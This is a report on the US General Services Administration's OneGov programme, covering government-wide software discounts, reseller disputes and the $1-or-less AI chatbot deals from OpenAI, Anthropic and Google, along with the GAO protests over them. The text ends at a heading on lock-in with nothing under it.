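# GSA's OneGov strategy: how the US government negotiates software and AI deals as one buyer

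## How OneGov began and how an agreement works

OneGov is a programme under which the United States government negotiates the price and terms of commercial software as a single customer. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs government-wide purchasing contracts, launched it on 29 April 2025. GSA agrees a discount and standard terms with a software maker, and federal agencies may then buy on those terms. GSA had signed 19 agreements by the end of 2025, according to its *End of Year OneGov Update*. The companies included Microsoft, Google, Adobe and Oracle, as well as the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The pace then slowed, and Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026) put the count at 20 on the first anniversary.

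Congress created GSA in 1949 to handle purchasing that all agencies have in common. Its Federal Acquisition Service (FAS) negotiates contracts and oversees more than $125 billion in business with about 16,000 companies (Will, 2026, *GSA appoints former banking exec as new government contracting head*). But agencies have kept their own contracting offices, and for years those offices negotiated separately for the same software.

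### The same software at different prices

Most of that software reached agencies through resellers such as Carahsoft, which hold a government contract and sell other companies' products through it. In GSA's *Launching the OneGov Strategy, for IT*, officials argued that this arrangement complicated invoices, left gaps in accountability and made it hard to see what the government was buying. The contracts had also not kept up as agencies moved from buying boxed software every few years to subscribing to cloud services that change constantly.

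The best evidence on prices comes from a review of Microsoft contracts that began in 2023. GSA staff collected the contracts of the 24 departments and large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act (the "CFO Act" agencies). They found more than 150 terms worth standardising because the wording and benefits varied between contracts. Resellers' prices also varied substantially, for reasons that GSA said were "not always driven by 'size of the prize'", so a large department could not count on paying less than a small one. GSA did not say how large the price differences were, although the case for a single negotiated price depends on them.

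The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, looked at the same 24 agencies in *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) and found that ten vendors accounted for most of the widely used licences. Vendors bundle several products into one licence, and agencies often had no usage figures for each product, so they could not tell whether they held the right number of licences. A central discount makes licences cheaper but does little to help an agency find out whether it has too many.

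### Earlier attempts to buy as one

GSA had tried government-wide software buying twenty years before. In 2004, it said its SmartBUY initiative would pool the government's purchases of commercial software "in an effort to achieve bulk savings", with GSA leading an interagency team that negotiated licences for products such as office software, databases and antivirus tools. According to GSA's *Offer Software through SmartBUY*, the agency requested quotations from competing companies, evaluated the offers on technical merit and price, and awarded a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders.

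The results appear to have been mixed. *IT Software*, a GSA post from around the end of fiscal year 2013, credits the agreements with saving $775 million on software costs, by GSA's own figures. Yet in 2012, eight years into the programme, GSA still listed product categories, including business intelligence, in which it had no SmartBUY agreement. The same problems persisted after the programme ended. GSA's *About ITVMO* cites different prices for the same products, different terms and duplicated effort as the reasons the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set up the IT Vendor Management Office in October 2020.

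The new office brought together GSA, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department. It began as an adviser, collecting data on prices paid and recommending negotiating strategies to agency buyers. In 2023 it took on a negotiation itself, the Governmentwide Microsoft Acquisition Strategy, which grew out of the contract review. At a two-day workshop, all 24 agencies cut the list of about 150 terms and price ideas to 24 requests. Officials then spent months going through the requests with Microsoft, and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency joined for the security items. Many of the requests required changes to long-standing corporate policy, and the two sides were still negotiating in October 2024. They reached an agreement in January 2025, MeriTalk reported.

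OneGov adopted almost all of this method. GSA studies what agencies pay, settles on common demands, takes them to the maker, and offers the result to every agency. GSA had already planned to repeat the process with other makers in fiscal year 2025. The Microsoft strategy differed mainly in its treatment of resellers. It was meant to produce one term sheet that would apply whichever reseller an agency used, not to replace the resellers as contract holders.

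### The two executive orders

President Trump signed the first of the two orders behind OneGov on 20 March 2025. In it, the White House's *Executive Order 14240* (2025), he put federal spending on common goods and services, the kind that nearly every agency buys, at about $490 billion a year, and set out to move that buying into GSA. He gave three main deadlines:

- Within 30 days, OMB was to make GSA's head the executive agent for all government-wide IT contracts. Other agencies run some of these, such as NASA's SEWP contract.
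- Within 60 days, agency heads were to propose how GSA might take over their domestic buying of common goods and services.
- Within 90 days, GSA was to send OMB a plan for doing so across the government.

The 60-day and 90-day instructions both include the words "where permitted by law". In the order, Trump did not tell any agency to buy a particular product or use a particular contract.

Trump issued the second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14271* (2025), on 15 April. It told agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable", a preference that Congress had written into law in 1994. Contracting officers had to review every open solicitation for something non-commercial, such as a custom-built system, and apply for approval with market research and a price analysis attached. The agency's senior procurement official must now approve or refuse each new non-commercial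 purchase in writing, and may ask OMB for a view. In *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), OMB asked agencies to report by 4 May 2026 the number and value of the non-commercial contracts they had awarded between mid-April and the end of September 2025.

The text of this second order mentions neither IT nor GSA, although MeriTalk wrote that it singled out IT. The order is only loosely connected with OneGov. An agency that has to justify a custom system has more reason to consider software already on the market, for which GSA was about to negotiate discounts.

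### The launch and the people in charge

GSA announced OneGov 40 days after the first order, before the agencies' proposals were due. In its release, GSA tied the programme to the order on commercial buying and did not mention the consolidation order. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Announces "OneGov Strategy" to Further Administration's Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025), read the launch as consistent with both.

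Officials promised agencies standard terms and prices for IT tools, makers a more predictable way to deal with the government, and taxpayers lower costs and better security. They said the main change from the past was dealing directly with original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), the companies that make the software. They cited the Microsoft agreement and a recent temporary price cut on Google Workspace as precedents. The first phase covered software, and later phases would cover hardware, infrastructure and cybersecurity services. Neither the release nor the accompanying blog post included a savings target.

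Josh Gruenbaum, the FAS commissioner, called OneGov "a more consistent, scalable, and efficient way to buy technology" and expected similar success in other categories. GSA (2025) had announced his appointment that January. He was a former private equity investor with no previous government experience. According to Federal News Network's *Gruenbaum leaving as GSA FAS commissioner* (2026), he was responsible for four rounds of letters demanding price data from contractors. Contractors said the letters had changed little directly, but GSA used some of the data to build OneGov. He also wanted to cap resellers' markups at 5%, but met strong resistance.

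Gruenbaum left FAS in April 2026, after spending much of the winter of 2025–26 on foreign affairs, including a meeting with Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin. By June he had left the government, according to Jewish Insider's *Josh Gruenbaum, ex-head of the Federal Acquisition Service and international negotiator* (2026). His deputy Laura Stanton, who had joined GSA as a management intern in 1997, took over as acting commissioner. On 4 November 2026 GSA named a permanent successor, Jennifer Hill, formerly chief financial officer of Bank of America Merrill Lynch and an adviser at GSA since February. Hill wants to hire 1,000 people, consolidate the government's buying further and bring in more customers, according to Robles's *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (2026).

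### An agreement from proposal to expiry

One of the smaller OneGov agreements, with the cybersecurity company Everfox, for example, covers a service that removes potentially malicious code from files before they enter a network. In August 2026, GSA's public page for the programme, *OneGov IT*, listed the service at 50% off the commercial list price until 30 September 2027.

To propose a deal, a maker fills in a form and sends GSA an overview of the company, a list of what it already sells to the government, a proposed discount and a spreadsheet of the products covered. GSA uses size to decide which makers to approach first. In its end-of-2025 update, it sorted makers of software and cloud services into four tiers. Every tier requires cloud products with FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval for cloud services.

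| Tier | Annual federal spending on the maker | Presence among the 24 CFO Act agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than $500 million | All 24 |
| 2 | $200–500 million | 18 or more |
| 3 | $50–200 million | 10 or more |
| 4 | $10–50 million | 5 or more |

GSA was focusing on Tier 1 at that point. It has since expanded beyond that tier, and in October 2026 it signed an agreement with (US)AI, a Maryland firm that qualifies as a small business.

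GSA also published criteria for the offer itself. It should cover individual products or services that are already on sale and widely used, and every agency should be able to claim it on both existing and new contracts. It should match or beat every discount now available, with savings that are easy to understand. GSA wants the offer to last until at least 30 September 2027, and ideally for the rest of the current administration. It also prefers dealing directly with the maker to going through a reseller. GSA did not weight these criteria, and it has not held makers strictly to them. Of the 23 offers on the August 2026 list, 12 were due to expire before the date GSA asks for, although GSA had agreed to several of those before it published that criterion.

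GSA picks the submissions it likes and negotiates discounts with their makers. Its negotiators draw on agencies' spending data, past prices and market research, and they ask for "best-and-final-first" pricing, meaning the maker should open with its lowest price. The talks also cover standard terms on support, security patches and access. GSA describes the process as competitive, but its published procedure does not have makers bid against each other, whereas a SmartBUY solicitation did.

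Everfox's 50% discount is off the list price, which large customers seldom pay for software, so an agency that already had a discount will see its bill fall by less than half. GSA advertises savings of 70 to 90% at the top of its page, but several of the discounts listed below are smaller, such as "up to 43%" for the identity-checking company ID.me.

An agency can use a discount only if it is on a contract the agency can order from. For all 23 offers, that contract is the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing set of pre-negotiated contracts with thousands of suppliers (its older name is the Federal Supply Schedule). Some makers hold a Schedule contract themselves, while others rely on a reseller that has one. For example, Govplace is the reseller authorised to offer Everfox's 50% discount.

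So GSA can negotiate a "direct" deal with a maker that agencies then buy through a reseller. On its page, GSA advertises both direct relationships that remove the markup and access "through value added resellers" on the Schedule. It says that resellers carry many of the early offers and calls this an intentional transition, after which it will move more of the offers to contracts with the makers. The move has been gradual. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) dates that contract to October 2026, about eighteen months after OneGov launched.

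Nothing is bought until an agency places an order against the Schedule contract. The order must follow the ordinary ordering rules, which GSA calls FAR 8.4, after their place in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The agency's contracting officer still has to obtain quotes, document that suppliers had a fair opportunity and observe the agency's own approval limits. The FAR 8.4 label is now somewhat out of date, because the recent rewrite of the regulation moves the Schedule procedures into GSA's own acquisition regulation, as OPM, the government's personnel agency, explained in its version of the new rules. An agency can also authorise one of its contractors in writing to order on its behalf.

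The OneGov price is a starting point for an agency's order. GSA says agencies may compete or negotiate an order further, and an agency can accept a better offer from a reseller or a rival maker. How much pressure this puts on sellers must depend on the product. Where the maker has authorised only one reseller, as Everfox's listing suggests, a competing quote for the same discounted product is hard to get, so the competition has to be between different products.

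When a OneGov offer expires, the discount ends but the underlying Schedule contract continues. An agency that buys later starts from the ordinary Schedule price unless GSA has negotiated a new offer. The deadline for placing an order can differ from the period the order covers. The file-sharing company Box, for example, closed its offer on 13 August 2026, with discounts that applied to a 12-month term. The renewal price may matter most to the agency, and a limited-time offer does not by itself set that price.

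No agency has promised to buy anything at any point in this sequence. A Schedule contract sets no quantity in advance, so GSA negotiates as one buyer but cannot guarantee that agencies will place orders. Everfox has halved its list price for the chance of more orders, with no guarantee of any.

### How far agencies are free to stay away

Whether an agency may ignore OneGov is less clear than whether an agreement binds it. GSA bases compliance on the consolidation order, which it says directs agencies to use centralised contracts for designated common IT needs. That goes further than the order's text, in which Trump asked agencies for proposals and GSA for a plan.

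In July 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in a memorandum, *Consolidating Federal Procurement Activities*, to make more use of GSA's central contracts and to shift some procurement work to GSA. Until then, the procurement rules had only encouraged agencies to use existing government-wide contracts, as Arnold & Porter's *OMB issues guidance to support smart aggressive consolidation* (2025) explains. OMB announced that the rules would require agencies to use these contracts and that an agency would need approval to buy elsewhere, according to Washington Technology's *New OMB memo lays out GSA's plan to consolidate contracts* (2025).

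The new text appeared on 14 August 2025. It created a class of "required use" contracts, as the Commerce Department (2025) noted when it adopted the change. The Transportation Department's first summary said that all "Best-in-Class" contracts (OMB's label for preferred government-wide contracts) would become mandatory. The department later corrected this to contracts that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a part of OMB, designates as required.

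Whether agencies must use a OneGov agreement therefore depends on whether it has been designated as required. GSA's August 2026 list marks none of the 23 offers as required, and on the same page GSA tells agencies that they remain free to choose the products that suit them. Even a designation would probably leave them much of that choice, because a rule that an agency must buy its software through a given contract governs only how it buys. The agency could still buy Everfox's product, a competitor's or nothing.

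GSA says it will encourage compliance through reporting, performance measures and regular contact with agencies' technology and procurement chiefs, and that it does not want "rigid, top-down controls". Agencies could decline to use OneGov, and take-up in the first year was consistent with that. Federal News Network reported that, by GSA's count, at least 16 of the 24 CFO Act agencies had used a OneGov contract by April 2026.

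## The first software deals and the role of resellers

GSA's first large agreements covered ordinary business software: email and office programs, databases and cloud computing. Google cut its price nineteen days before GSA launched OneGov, and Oracle and Microsoft followed later in 2025. These were the terms at signing:

| | Google | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
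| Products | Workspace (email, documents, video meetings) | Databases and other licensed software; Oracle's cloud | Microsoft 365, the Azure cloud, the AI assistant Copilot and others |
| Main discount | 71% | 75% on licensed software | Copilot free for up to 12 months; other discounts vary |
| Deadline for agencies | 30 September 2025 | 30 November 2025 | September 2026 |
| Seller | Google's distributors, including Carahsoft | Four resellers | Not named |
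| Forecast saving | Up to $2 billion over three years | No dollar figure | $3.1 billion in the first year |

The other early deals were with Adobe for document software, Elastic for search software and Salesforce for its messaging service, Slack.

### Google Workspace

The Workspace discount was a flat 71% on orders of any size. Agencies had previously negotiated their own discounts, which GSA described as lower, and small agencies probably had the most to gain from the change. The price covered one bundle of Enterprise Plus, an edition for large organisations, and Assured Controls Plus, a security and compliance add-on. Google sales executive Orlando (2025) explained in *New Google Workspace cost-saving offer available for U.S. federal government* that the company's AI tools Gemini and NotebookLM came at no extra cost.

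An agency paid $29 for a licence with a Schedule price of $100. By August 2026 GSA was listing a 67% discount, available until 31 December 2026. At that rate the same licence costs $33, nearly 14% more. An agency that had to renew at the full $100 would pay more than three times what it first paid.

*Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), an article on the reseller Carahsoft's site, lists prices of $257.40 a year for the Enterprise Plus bundle and $176.64 for one aimed at frontline workers. It gives the discount as "up to 68%" in one place and "up to 69%" in another. The two prices are exactly 67% off $780 and 68% off $552, so GSA and Carahsoft may be quoting different bundles, but that would not explain the 69% figure.

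Google forecast savings of up to $2 billion, which Orlando said depended on "government-wide adoption". That was never likely, because Microsoft 365 had long been the government's dominant office software, according to Washington Technology's *Google, GSA agree to major governmentwide software discount*, and agencies had less than six months to order. The 71% discount compares two Google prices, so it is a poor guide to what an agency would save by switching. That depends on what the agency was paying Microsoft and what the move costs.

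The Transportation Department did switch, ordering Workspace for up to five years on 27 September 2025, three days before the offer closed. Jack Albright, its deputy chief information officer, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the Transportation Department’s technology transformation* (2025) that the discount "got us to the table" but that the department switched because of Google's AI tools. He called any savings a byproduct. The department planned to move 12,500 people in February 2026 and more than 50,000 in all. Until the move is complete, it is running both Microsoft's and Google's tools and may be paying for both.

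HigherGov's public record of the order, *47QSWA18D008F-693JJ325F00266N* (2025), lists Carahsoft as the department's contractor. The record classes the order as fully competed, but the department received only one bid. The order has a ceiling of $89.1 million, and the department had committed about $11,000 of that two days after the award. The first term ran to September 2026, with possible extensions to 2030. The order's fixed price should protect the department from a price rise when the OneGov offer ends.

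### Oracle

Oracle's 75% discount applied to licensed software, mainly databases and the integration, security and analytics programs that go with them. Agencies also got what GSA called "substantial base discounts" on Oracle's cloud services, though GSA didn't give a percentage. Oracle also promised never to charge agencies more than commercial customers for government-grade security.

The cloud terms gave agencies a credit of 33 cents towards Oracle technology and technical support for every dollar of eligible Oracle Cloud services they used. An agency could eliminate a $100,000 support bill by using about $303,000 of Oracle Cloud. The credit is worth most to agencies that already planned to buy that much cloud computing, and it gives other agencies a reason to spend more.

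Oracle also waived its egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, when an agency moved existing work from Oracle's government clouds to another authorised provider. This made Oracle easier to leave. But GSA and Oracle also agreed to help agencies move to Oracle's cloud from software on their own machines and from other companies' cloud databases, which meant GSA was helping one supplier win business from its competitors.

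Four resellers with Schedule contracts sold the discounted products: Mythics, Affigent, DLT Solutions and Dynamic Systems. Oracle's *5 Things Federal Agencies Should Know About OneGov* lists them and shows that the company extended the offer from November 2025 to May 2026. By August 2026, GSA no longer listed the offer. GSA announced the deal without forecasting savings in dollars, so there is no official estimate to check the results against.

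### Microsoft

Microsoft's offer was mostly for agencies that already used its software. Microsoft 365 comes in two government plans, G3 and G5, and G5 adds advanced threat protection, data analysis and telephone services. Only G5 customers could get Copilot free for up to a year. GSA promised "substantial discounts" after that but gave no figures. Agencies could opt in to any part of the deal until September 2026 and keep some of the prices for up to 36 months.

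According to GSA's August 2026 list, agencies get 25% off G5, 20% off their use of Azure, 50% off Sentinel, a security monitoring tool, and 75% off Entra ID Governance, which controls who has access to what. Microsoft also waives egress fees. Dynamics 365, a set of business applications, was free for up to a year for eligible uses. Agencies on G3 get 70% off the usual price of upgrading to G5.

That last discount makes the $3.1 billion forecast hard to interpret. Suppose the upgrade normally costs $100 per user. An agency that takes the offer pays $30 more than it did before, but on paper it has saved $70. The free year of Copilot raises the same problem, since an agency might never have bought Copilot at full price. GSA did not publish the calculation behind the $3.1 billion, so outsiders cannot separate reductions in existing bills from discounts on new products. The figure also depends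 on a level of take-up that GSA did not state.

### Why the makers agreed

An extra software licence costs its maker very little to supply, so a deep discount can be profitable if it brings in a sale the maker would not otherwise have made. The same discount on a product the customer already pays for reduces the maker's income. This probably explains much of the difference between the offers. Google had several hundred thousand government users, but most agencies were Microsoft customers, so Google could cut its price by 71% and lose relatively little. Microsoft took only 20 to 25% off Azure and G5. It kept its largest discounts for things many customers had not yet bought, including the upgrade to G5 and the AI assistant.

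Oracle's case is less obvious, because it too had many federal customers. But its 75% discount applied to licences, so an agency that already owned its licences would benefit only if it bought more. Oracle's longer-term aim was to move agencies to the cloud. Oracle (2025) presented the licence discount as help for systems that had to stay on an agency's own machines, and wrote that immediate savings were "only where we start" before turning to its migration services.

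The federal government is also a valuable customer. *Google Cloud And Oracle Aggressively Discount To Keep US Federal Business*, from the research firm Forrester, points to predictable income over several years and to a strategy known as "land and expand", in which a supplier that gets into one agency finds it easier to sell to the next. Forrester linked the short deadlines to the end of the government's financial year on 30 September, when agencies try to spend what is left in their budgets. The Transportation order fits that explanation. GSA was also pressing the cloud companies for better prices, and once Google had agreed to a 71% discount, its competitors would have found it harder to offer none.

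### GSA's case for direct contracts

GSA negotiated all three deals with the software makers, but agencies bought Google's and Oracle's products from resellers. GSA did not name a seller when it announced the Microsoft deal. Some of GSA's arguments for moving to direct contracts are stronger than others.

Josh Gruenbaum argued most forcefully about cost while he ran the Federal Acquisition Service. In Washington Technology's *GSA expands contract reviews to resellers* (2025), he described resellers' markups as "a 5%-7% tax on the American people for very little benefit". GSA had just written to ten suppliers, including Carahsoft and Mythics, asking what they paid the makers and what they added. It planned to build a scorecard that might lead to a cap on markups.

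Even on Gruenbaum's figures, the resellers' share is small compared with the discounts. If the $29 Workspace licence includes a markup of 5 to 7%, a direct contract with Google would have saved another $1.40 to $1.90. The price cut negotiated with Google had already saved $71.

Part of those two dollars pays for necessary work. GSA says it does not assume services "become less expensive by changing who holds the contract". Under a direct contract, the maker would often hire the same resellers to handle logistics, provide security-cleared staff and manage payment terms. The government would still pay their charges, either through the maker's price or as a separate item.

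Agencies can all get the same price through a reseller, although GSA also cites uniform pricing as an argument for direct contracts. The Google deal gave every agency the same price with a reseller in place, and GSA itself says the baseline price should hold whichever channel an agency uses.

Accountability is a better reason to contract directly with the software maker. When an agency buys through a reseller, its contract is with the reseller, even though the maker decides how the product works and when to fix it. A direct contract would make the maker answerable to the government for price, performance and security. It would also make the product's price visible. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of FAS, told a webinar in August 2026 that the government struggles to compare offers when one price covers the software and all the related services (Washington Technology, *GSA's agenda for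 resellers focuses on service pricing transparency*, 2026).

### The resellers' objections

In January 2026 GSA asked resellers to explain what they add. An earlier FAS review had found "significant variance" in their services and markups, according to a letter from Gruenbaum quoted by MeriTalk. GSA said it might introduce extra controls on hardware markups above a certain percentage. OneGov had so far dealt mostly in software, so the resellers' answers bear only partly on the deals with Google, Oracle and Microsoft.

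The fullest public reply is the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Request for Information on Value Added Resellers* (2026). The coalition is a trade association whose members sell the government more than $145 billion of goods and services a year. Its president, Roger Waldron, wrote in the letter that resellers design systems from several makers' products, install them, move data and deal with security rules. They also carry costs that the buyer seldom sees, such as insurance, financing and returns. He added that some makers do not want a government contract because federal terms are burdensome or the government is a small part of their business.

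Waldron argued that resellers' survival in the commercial market proves their worth, because companies would already buy from the maker if that were cheaper. Their survival is reasonable evidence that many customers want resellers' services, but it does not show that a simple renewal of office software needs them or that the government pays a fair price for them. Federal buyers are also more restricted than companies, since they can use only sellers with suitable contracts.

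He also argued that requiring sellers to separate product costs from labour costs would hurt small firms, because it would in effect turn fixed-price contracts into ones where the government reimburses the contractor's costs. Small firms lack the accounting systems for such contracts, he argued, and the government would take on the risk of overruns. This seems overstated, because a reseller can quote one fixed price for a licence and another for installing it, and still bear the loss if installation takes longer than planned. The objection is stronger against forcing resellers to disclose what they pay the maker, which would require more detailed records and reveal commercial terms.

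The association also expects less competition. A reseller can recommend several makers' products, while a maker will recommend its own, so if GSA drives resellers out, agencies could end up tied to one supplier and paying more. This is a real danger for complicated projects, but resellers do not guarantee competition, as the single bid for the Transportation order shows.

### GSA's reply and the small firms

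By August 2026, GSA's tone had changed. Gruenbaum had left, and Stanton told the webinar that GSA would always want resellers involved because buying technology is so complex. She said GSA had received 130 responses to its request, and that some respondents were willing to price products and services separately. Price Reporter's *GSA Shares Results of SIN 33411 VAR Industry RFI*, a post by a consultancy that helps companies win GSA contracts, gave the number as 136 and reported strong opposition to being required to disclose markups.

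GSA now wants a clear price for the product and a separate one for the reseller's work. Stanton said that over the next three to five years it will push to see a technology's full lifetime cost, including services. It is also preparing guidance for agency buyers on how to judge those services. Separate prices would address much of the problem of hidden margins while leaving resellers in business. They would also go further than a direct contract alone, which could still bundle the two prices.

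Many small resellers hold government contracts in their own name, and under direct contracts they would work for the maker instead. GSA acknowledges that disruption to small firms is one of the most common worries about OneGov. It says makers holding the main contract will have to show "meaningful" subcontracting and partnering with small businesses, in line with federal goals. A small firm that mainly sells engineering or security work could do well under this arrangement, but one that mainly resells licences would lose control of the customer relationship and the price, and its income would depend on the maker's choice of partners.

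The effect will differ from deal to deal. The record of the Transportation order lists Carahsoft as a large business, so a direct contract with Google would not have taken that order from a small firm. It might have taken work from any smaller companies Carahsoft uses, but the record listed no subcontracts at that early stage.

In November 2025, GSA announced the first direct contract, with the AI search company Perplexity (GSA, 2025). In July 2026, it was asking other makers to extend their temporary discounts while they continued to discuss becoming direct contractors, according to Washington Technology's *GSA strikes new OneGov deal with CORAS* (2026). A maker with its own Schedule contract has to handle the government's terms and paperwork itself, which is part of what it has been paying resellers to do.

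In October 2026, (US)AI, known for its Intelligent Computing Platform, became the first small business with a direct OneGov contract. It is offering agencies discounts on licences and pilot projects until 30 September 2028, Konkel reported. The contract shows that a small software maker can get a direct deal, even though GSA began with the largest suppliers. But (US)AI sells its own software. The contract does not protect small firms that resell other companies' products, and those firms have the most to lose from direct deals.

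## The AI offers at a dollar or less

In August 2025 GSA extended OneGov to AI chatbots, at discounts close to 100%. Within about two weeks it announced offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that each cost a whole agency a dollar or less. Offers from xAI and Perplexity followed, and a civilian agency could then buy all five for $3.14. xAI charged $0.42 for its Grok models over 18 months, the longest term GSA had agreed to for AI until then, and Perplexity charged $0.25 for its AI search service.

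| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 21 August 2025 |
| Product | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Gemini for Government |
| Price per agency | $1 | $1 | $0.47 |
| Eligible buyers | Any federal body | Civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | All federal agencies |
| End of offer, as first set | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | End of 2026 |
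| Published renewal terms | No automatic renewal | None | A per-user price, not stated |

The prices had little to do with costs. Elon Musk chose 42 cents as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

### What the money bought

Agencies could already buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, from the Schedule for $191 per user a year. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Under the new offer, it paid $1, however many users it had. GSA (2025) also announced introductory training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models.

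Anthropic also charged $1 per agency, so a department with 10,000 users owed $1 in total. GSA's online list of offers has at times shown a price of "$1 per user" for both Claude and ChatGPT, but when GSA (2025) announced the Claude offer, it headed the terms "Access for $1 Per Agency". The reseller's sales sheet, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, also gives the price per organisation.

The OpenAI and Anthropic offers mainly covered chatting with the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Enterprise to U.S. government agencies* noted that OpenAI had left out its API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. An employee could ask ChatGPT to summarise a document, but an agency that wanted its own case-handling system to do so automatically had to pay separately. In its public-sector guidance, Anthropic directs agencies that want a FedRAMP-authorised API to Amazon's and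 Google's clouds, where they typically pay by use. Claude for Government also lacked the programming tool Claude Code. Google's 47-cent offer included more. GSA listed search across an organisation's information, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, and a way for employees to build their own AI agents.

The chat services also had limits. After the first 60 days, agencies had to buy credits to use ChatGPT's advanced models, according to Carahsoft's purchase guide. Every subscription ended on 30 September 2026 regardless of when it started, so an agency that signed up in June 2026 got four months at most. GSA had promised Anthropic's "frontier models", but according to Carahsoft's sheet, the offer included only the Haiku and Sonnet models and not Opus, Anthropic's more powerful line.

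Claude for Government had FedRAMP High authorisation, which allowed agencies to use it for sensitive unclassified work, while Claude for Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation. Google's individual features also had High authorisation, but the company was still working out how the combined platform would comply, a spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Google's 'Gemini for Government' offers AI platform to federal agencies*. ChatGPT Enterprise had no authorisation at launch, but OpenAI has since obtained Moderate authorisation for a FedRAMP version of ChatGPT.

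None of the three companies published a price for the second year. OpenAI said agencies would have to sign a paid agreement or stop using the service, and an Anthropic spokesperson promised to balance "accessibility with affordability". Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* said Google's customers "must renew at a per user price", but didn't give the price. At Anthropic's standard price for Claude for Government of $60 per user a month, 1,000 users would cost $720,000 a year.

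### How the offers served the AI Action Plan

GSA linked all three offers to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. FedScoop reported that the plan required agencies to give employees access to large language models, the technology behind these chatbots, if they could benefit from them. At ordinary prices, an agency would have had to find money for thousands of subscriptions before knowing whether its staff would use them. The nominal price removed that obstacle, and FedScoop's sources also saw it as a way to get officials to approve AI tools faster.

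The plan had also asked for an "AI procurement toolbox." In response, GSA launched USAi, a service that lets agencies test several companies' models before they buy. The launch came a week before GSA announced the Google offer.

The offers widened access to AI products. About 90,000 federal employees were using ChatGPT when OpenAI's offer began, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because Smeltzer's includes everyone with access to an AI product, whether or not they used it.

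### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small company in Bentonville, Virginia, that sells AI services to the government, made the first formal challenge. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, is a former chief software officer of the Air Force. The company sells its products through Carahsoft, the same reseller that carried the OpenAI and Anthropic offers. On 15 August 2025 Ask Sage protested both offers to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also decides disputes over federal contract awards. A week later it protested the Google offer on much the same grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*.

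In Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Chaillan objected on security grounds that the products had not gone through FedRAMP and did not meet the rules for sensitive unclassified information or export-controlled military data. He was right that ChatGPT Enterprise lacked FedRAMP authorisation. Anthropic's guidance also allows export-controlled data only through Amazon's Bedrock service, which was not part of its $1 offer. But the offer included Claude for Government, which had FedRAMP authorisation and could handle sensitive unclassified information.

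He also argued that the procurement rules require the government to pay catalogue or market prices for commercial products. He said that a volume discount was acceptable, but that he did not know how a $1 price had "got past legal reviews". This seems one of the weaker objections, since such pricing rules mainly protect the government from paying too much.

The objections about competition and lock-in were closely related. Chaillan complained that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* makes the legal argument that a very low first-year price, with no prices for later years, could give some vendors an unfair advantage and reduce meaningful competition afterwards. A small firm like Ask Sage could hardly match a price of $1 for a year, and by the second year its potential customers might have settled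 on a rival.

Ask Sage's last complaint was that GSA had sold the offers through a large reseller, although OneGov was supposed to deal directly with makers. The complaint described the arrangement accurately, but an agency can depart from its own strategy without breaking a procurement rule.

Chaillan also accused GSA of misleading agencies, because the dollar covered only the chat interface and agencies would have to pay the regular fees for secure access to the models. He said the offers "can't be used in any meaningful way". Agencies still placed more than 120 orders, so many of them evidently saw some use in a chatbot without the API.

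### Why GAO did not decide the merits

GAO dismissed the protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 18 December 2025. The two decisions, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) on OpenAI and a second *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) on Anthropic, are nearly identical, and both depend on how GSA created the offers.

Carahsoft's Schedule contract covers products from more than 300 companies. GSA added ChatGPT to it in June 2024 and Claude in July 2025, then modified the contract's price list to introduce the $1 prices. GAO can hear protests about solicitations and contract awards, but it generally treats changes made after award as contract administration, which it does not review. Ask Sage's protest almost certainly concerned such a change, because it asked GAO to terminate the part of Carahsoft's contract that contained the $1 price.

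An exception applies when a modification goes beyond the scope of the original contract, because the agency would normally have to hold a competition for the extra work. Ask Sage relied on this exception only after GSA had asked GAO to dismiss the case. GAO did not consider whether the $1 offers went beyond the contract's scope, because only an "interested party" may raise that point and it found that Ask Sage was not one. An interested party is an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract, whereas Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. Ask Sage argued that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic through the same contract, but GAO held that a supplier's lost sales are not a direct enough interest.

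GAO therefore never ruled on security, pricing, competition or lock-in, and its decisions don't establish whether the offers were lawful. If GSA had awarded new contracts directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, GAO could have reviewed those awards, although Ask Sage would still have had to show that it was a competitor for them. Using a reseller's existing contract made the offers harder to challenge. In a statement to Washington Technology (*GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*), Chaillan accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes".

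### Tillipman's argument about lock-in

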